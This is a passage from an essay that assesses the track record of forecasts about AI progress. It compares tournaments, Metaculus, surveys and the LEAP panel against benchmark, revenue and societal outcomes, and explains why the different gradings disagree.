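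"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had also made a directional forecast. It said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, so substantial progress would take better algorithms and not just larger models. That was partly right, since Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, but the progress took only about a year and a half.

Minerva's result appeared on 30 June 2022, the closing day. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. How accurate a forecast for a specific date looks can therefore depend on when one company publishes. Even so, the forecasters underestimated progress. They had expected 21% by June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

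Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But he had paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety did not face that limit, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% even for 2026.

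Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contestants did. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following June, and he later graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result fell slightly below his median forecast, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, fell slightly above it, at the 66th. Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's contestants did worst this time, and the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

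He had also written down why he expected the scores to rise, so his explanation can be checked too. For MMLU, he correctly expected the gains to come from better general-purpose models rather than special training for the test. For MATH, he named most of the improvements that mattered but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. He also didn't consider that the next model to set the record might have less specialised training than Minerva. That model was trained on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

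This is a good result for two questions, but it depended partly on the rules. The researchers who set the 2023 record on MATH gained about ten more points with a further technique, but those points didn't count because the technique relied on training data that the rules excluded. Under looser rules, Steinhardt's forecasts would probably have been too low on both tests.

### The tournament of 2022

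The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its four stages and the rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

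| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Because AI reached the gold standard, the superforecasters' Brier score on the olympiad question is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The logarithmic scores are −3.77 and −2.45, respectively.

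The gold medal therefore favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7 (0.086/0.023). If no AI had won, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.07 (0.977/0.914). They would need about twenty independent results of that kind to offset one gold medal. The experts' 8.6% is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his dispute over the olympiad. The gold medal favours Yudkowsky's 16% over the superforecasters' figure by a factor of 7.

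Multiplying the ratios for the four questions in the table gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. Their real advantage is much smaller, because the questions clearly weren't independent and better language models account for all four results. Over the tournament as a whole, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So general caution about new technology does not explain the two groups' low forecasts for AI.

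The organisers also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The typical participant beat neither. The no-change rule was hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, though it must have done badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

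In the argument over Yudkowsky's record, Jotto999 had said that someone who is well calibrated over three years surely has a better chance of being well calibrated over thirty. The tournament gives little help in applying that idea, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The best forecasters may still have better judgement about the distant future, but they disagree about it, so nobody can use their record to choose between the optimists and the pessimists.

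One of the questions still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### The record of Metaculus

Metaculus has run AI questions for longer than anyone else in this section, and its record is better than Hypermind's but not outstanding. It analysed 152 resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numeric. On the yes-or-no questions, the users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182.

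The site's staff published these figures to answer a critic who had called the AI forecasts "near chance". They pointed out that always saying 50% scores 0.25, and that even perfectly calibrated forecasts on these questions would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But always saying 50% is easy to beat. If 29% of the questions had ended in "yes", someone who said 29% every time would also have scored about 0.207. The result on numerical questions is more convincing, because the combined forecast had a penalty of 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

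Alexander cites a comparison with a tougher benchmark, a formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula on 56 AI questions, but by less than on all 1,373 questions in the sample (0.88 against 1.25). AI may be harder to forecast than politics, or the site's question writers may choose harder questions about AI.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined whether Metaculus forecasters expected too much progress or too little, using 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts leaned neither way because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

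Prieto warns against reading too much into the overestimates. Some of the computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The forecasts also scored lower than usual for the site, despite cash prizes. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions, on a scale where spreading probability evenly scores 0.

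### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They were an unusually bullish group: half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas Grace's respondents in 2023 had put it at 2047. The table shows the group's median forecasts. In the first column, the scores for RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's reasoning model o3. AI Digest updated the starting scores several weeks after it released the survey, so some early respondents probably worked from lower figures.

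| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
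| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were very good, except for Cybench and, to a lesser extent, OSWorld. Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny.

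The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure dated from August 2024 and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed, giving 60% for computer security, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many had correctly doubted that a model would invent new kinds of weapon, but OpenAI's definition also covered giving useful help to beginners. OpenAI dropped a fourth rating, for persuasion, so nobody could settle that question.

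People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore didn't help settle which group was right about HLMI.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the panel forecasts about Millennium problems in earlier sections. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute plans to send new questions every month until 2028.

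The panel's clearest miss so far is on FrontierMath. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026, with over four years to go.

Part of that rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and an AI can match a wrong answer only by luck. The panel had forecast scores on the old version. But the corrections can't explain most of a miss this large, since the best score on the old version had reached about 40% by the end of 2025.

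The forecasts for METR's time horizon began to look too low even sooner. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

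The panel also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. At METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, that would take about 17 months, until September 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow considerably or they didn't extrapolate the trend. Superforecasters were closer to the trend than experts were, the reverse of 2022.

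Cotra came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's 2025 survey, but even she found 2026 difficult to forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that the forecast she published in January for METR's time horizon at 50% success already seemed clearly too low by early March.

Superforecasters also forecast when AI would beat their score on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with human ones. In results from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the published summary misrepresented the full report. By July several models were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The 2028 forecast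 remains open because it was about beating the superforecasters' score rather than matching it, but it looks more likely to prove too late than too early.

The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported one of LEAP's most quoted results as a probability. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. It then reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers objected that expecting 23% of a group to choose an option is different from giving that option a 23% chance. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. The institute agreed, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives the figure as a share of the panel.

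### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes and found that nearly everyone had underestimated what would happen. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures they had $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the leading company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

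Todd's own forecasts make it unusually easy to judge direction and dates separately. His March 2025 account of what would drive progress has held up so far, but he judges that about three of his numbers for the end of 2026 are on track and three or four are too low. He later made five formal forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. Three look likely to end inside the ranges he gave, and the other two were too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test on which AI had reached 53% a year before his deadline.

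He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He had also misjudged how scores rise. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He made both mistakes even though he knew what would drive progress.

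His errors were not all in the same direction. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. Like most forecasters, he expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and so far it has.

### Predictions that expected too much

By contrast, Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* found that nine of twelve predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. Taylor collects notable predictions every year and grades those that have come due. Only one of the twelve underestimated AI, and it was Taylor's own, about whether a language model could solve a particular word puzzle. Another, about training methods, was partly right. The last was Gary Marcus's correct prediction that no AI would complete more than four tasks on an agreed list.

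Some of the nine were far-fetched, such as one person's prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Others were only a little early. Another forecaster expected a freely downloadable model as good as o3 by the third quarter of 2025, and one arrived in the fourth. A third gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about eight months after the deadline. The researchers in Grace's 2024 survey were much further off.

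The State of AI Report, which attributes its misses more to timing than to direction, has a similar record. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked this prediction a miss in 2024 and now describes it as overtaken by events. With partly correct predictions counted as half, it scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. At least one miss came from expecting too little, when it wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade. For the predictions it made in 2025, it counts two hits, five partials and three misses, which makes that one of its weakest years.

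### Why the gradings disagree

Most of the conflict comes from differences in who made the forecasts. Steinhardt, LEAP and the 2022 tournament collected answers from everyone who took part, including people who expected little to happen. Taylor's list contains people who chose to make striking predictions about the next year or two, and Taylor notes that such people are more likely to expect impressive AI. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in older predictions: people who volunteered predictions tended to give earlier dates than people who answered surveys.

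The same set of forecasts can look too early or too late, depending on which ones are counted. Suppose ten people each predict a different year for some event, from 2025 to 2034, and it happens in 2027. At the end of 2025, only one prediction has come due, and it was too early. The median of all ten falls between 2029 and 2030, which is too late.

Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. The experts among them started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. The tournament's forecast was already too low by a factor of more than five, years before 2030. The State of AI Report predicted a $1 billion training run by 2024, which was too early.

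Selection also explains why AI Digest's respondents did so well on benchmarks. They expected fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast. They forecast 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The respondents' revenue forecast shows that they weren't better forecasters in general.

What people are forecasting matters just as much. Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, and recent revenue forecasts have also been too low. Forecasts of society's reaction have more often been too high, including AI Digest's forecast of public concern and the predictions of mass unemployment in Taylor's list. A score can jump on the day a company releases a model, as it did with Minerva. Employers and voters take longer to respond, so someone who correctly foresees the model may still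 expect its effects years too early.

A forecast's deadline also affects the verdict, since a prediction due within a year counts as a miss if it comes true after 15 months. Todd finds that what company leaders promised within six months tended to take between six and 18, and so judges them more kindly. Taylor grades the same kind of promise strictly. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Taylor marks this false as of September. The two gradings are compatible, but Taylor's is more useful to a reader who needs to know the month, and Todd's to one planning several years ahead.

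Jobs will provide a harder test because the forecasts differ so much. In 2025 Elon Musk agreed with a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% over the same period, less than the 6.8% that past growth would imply.
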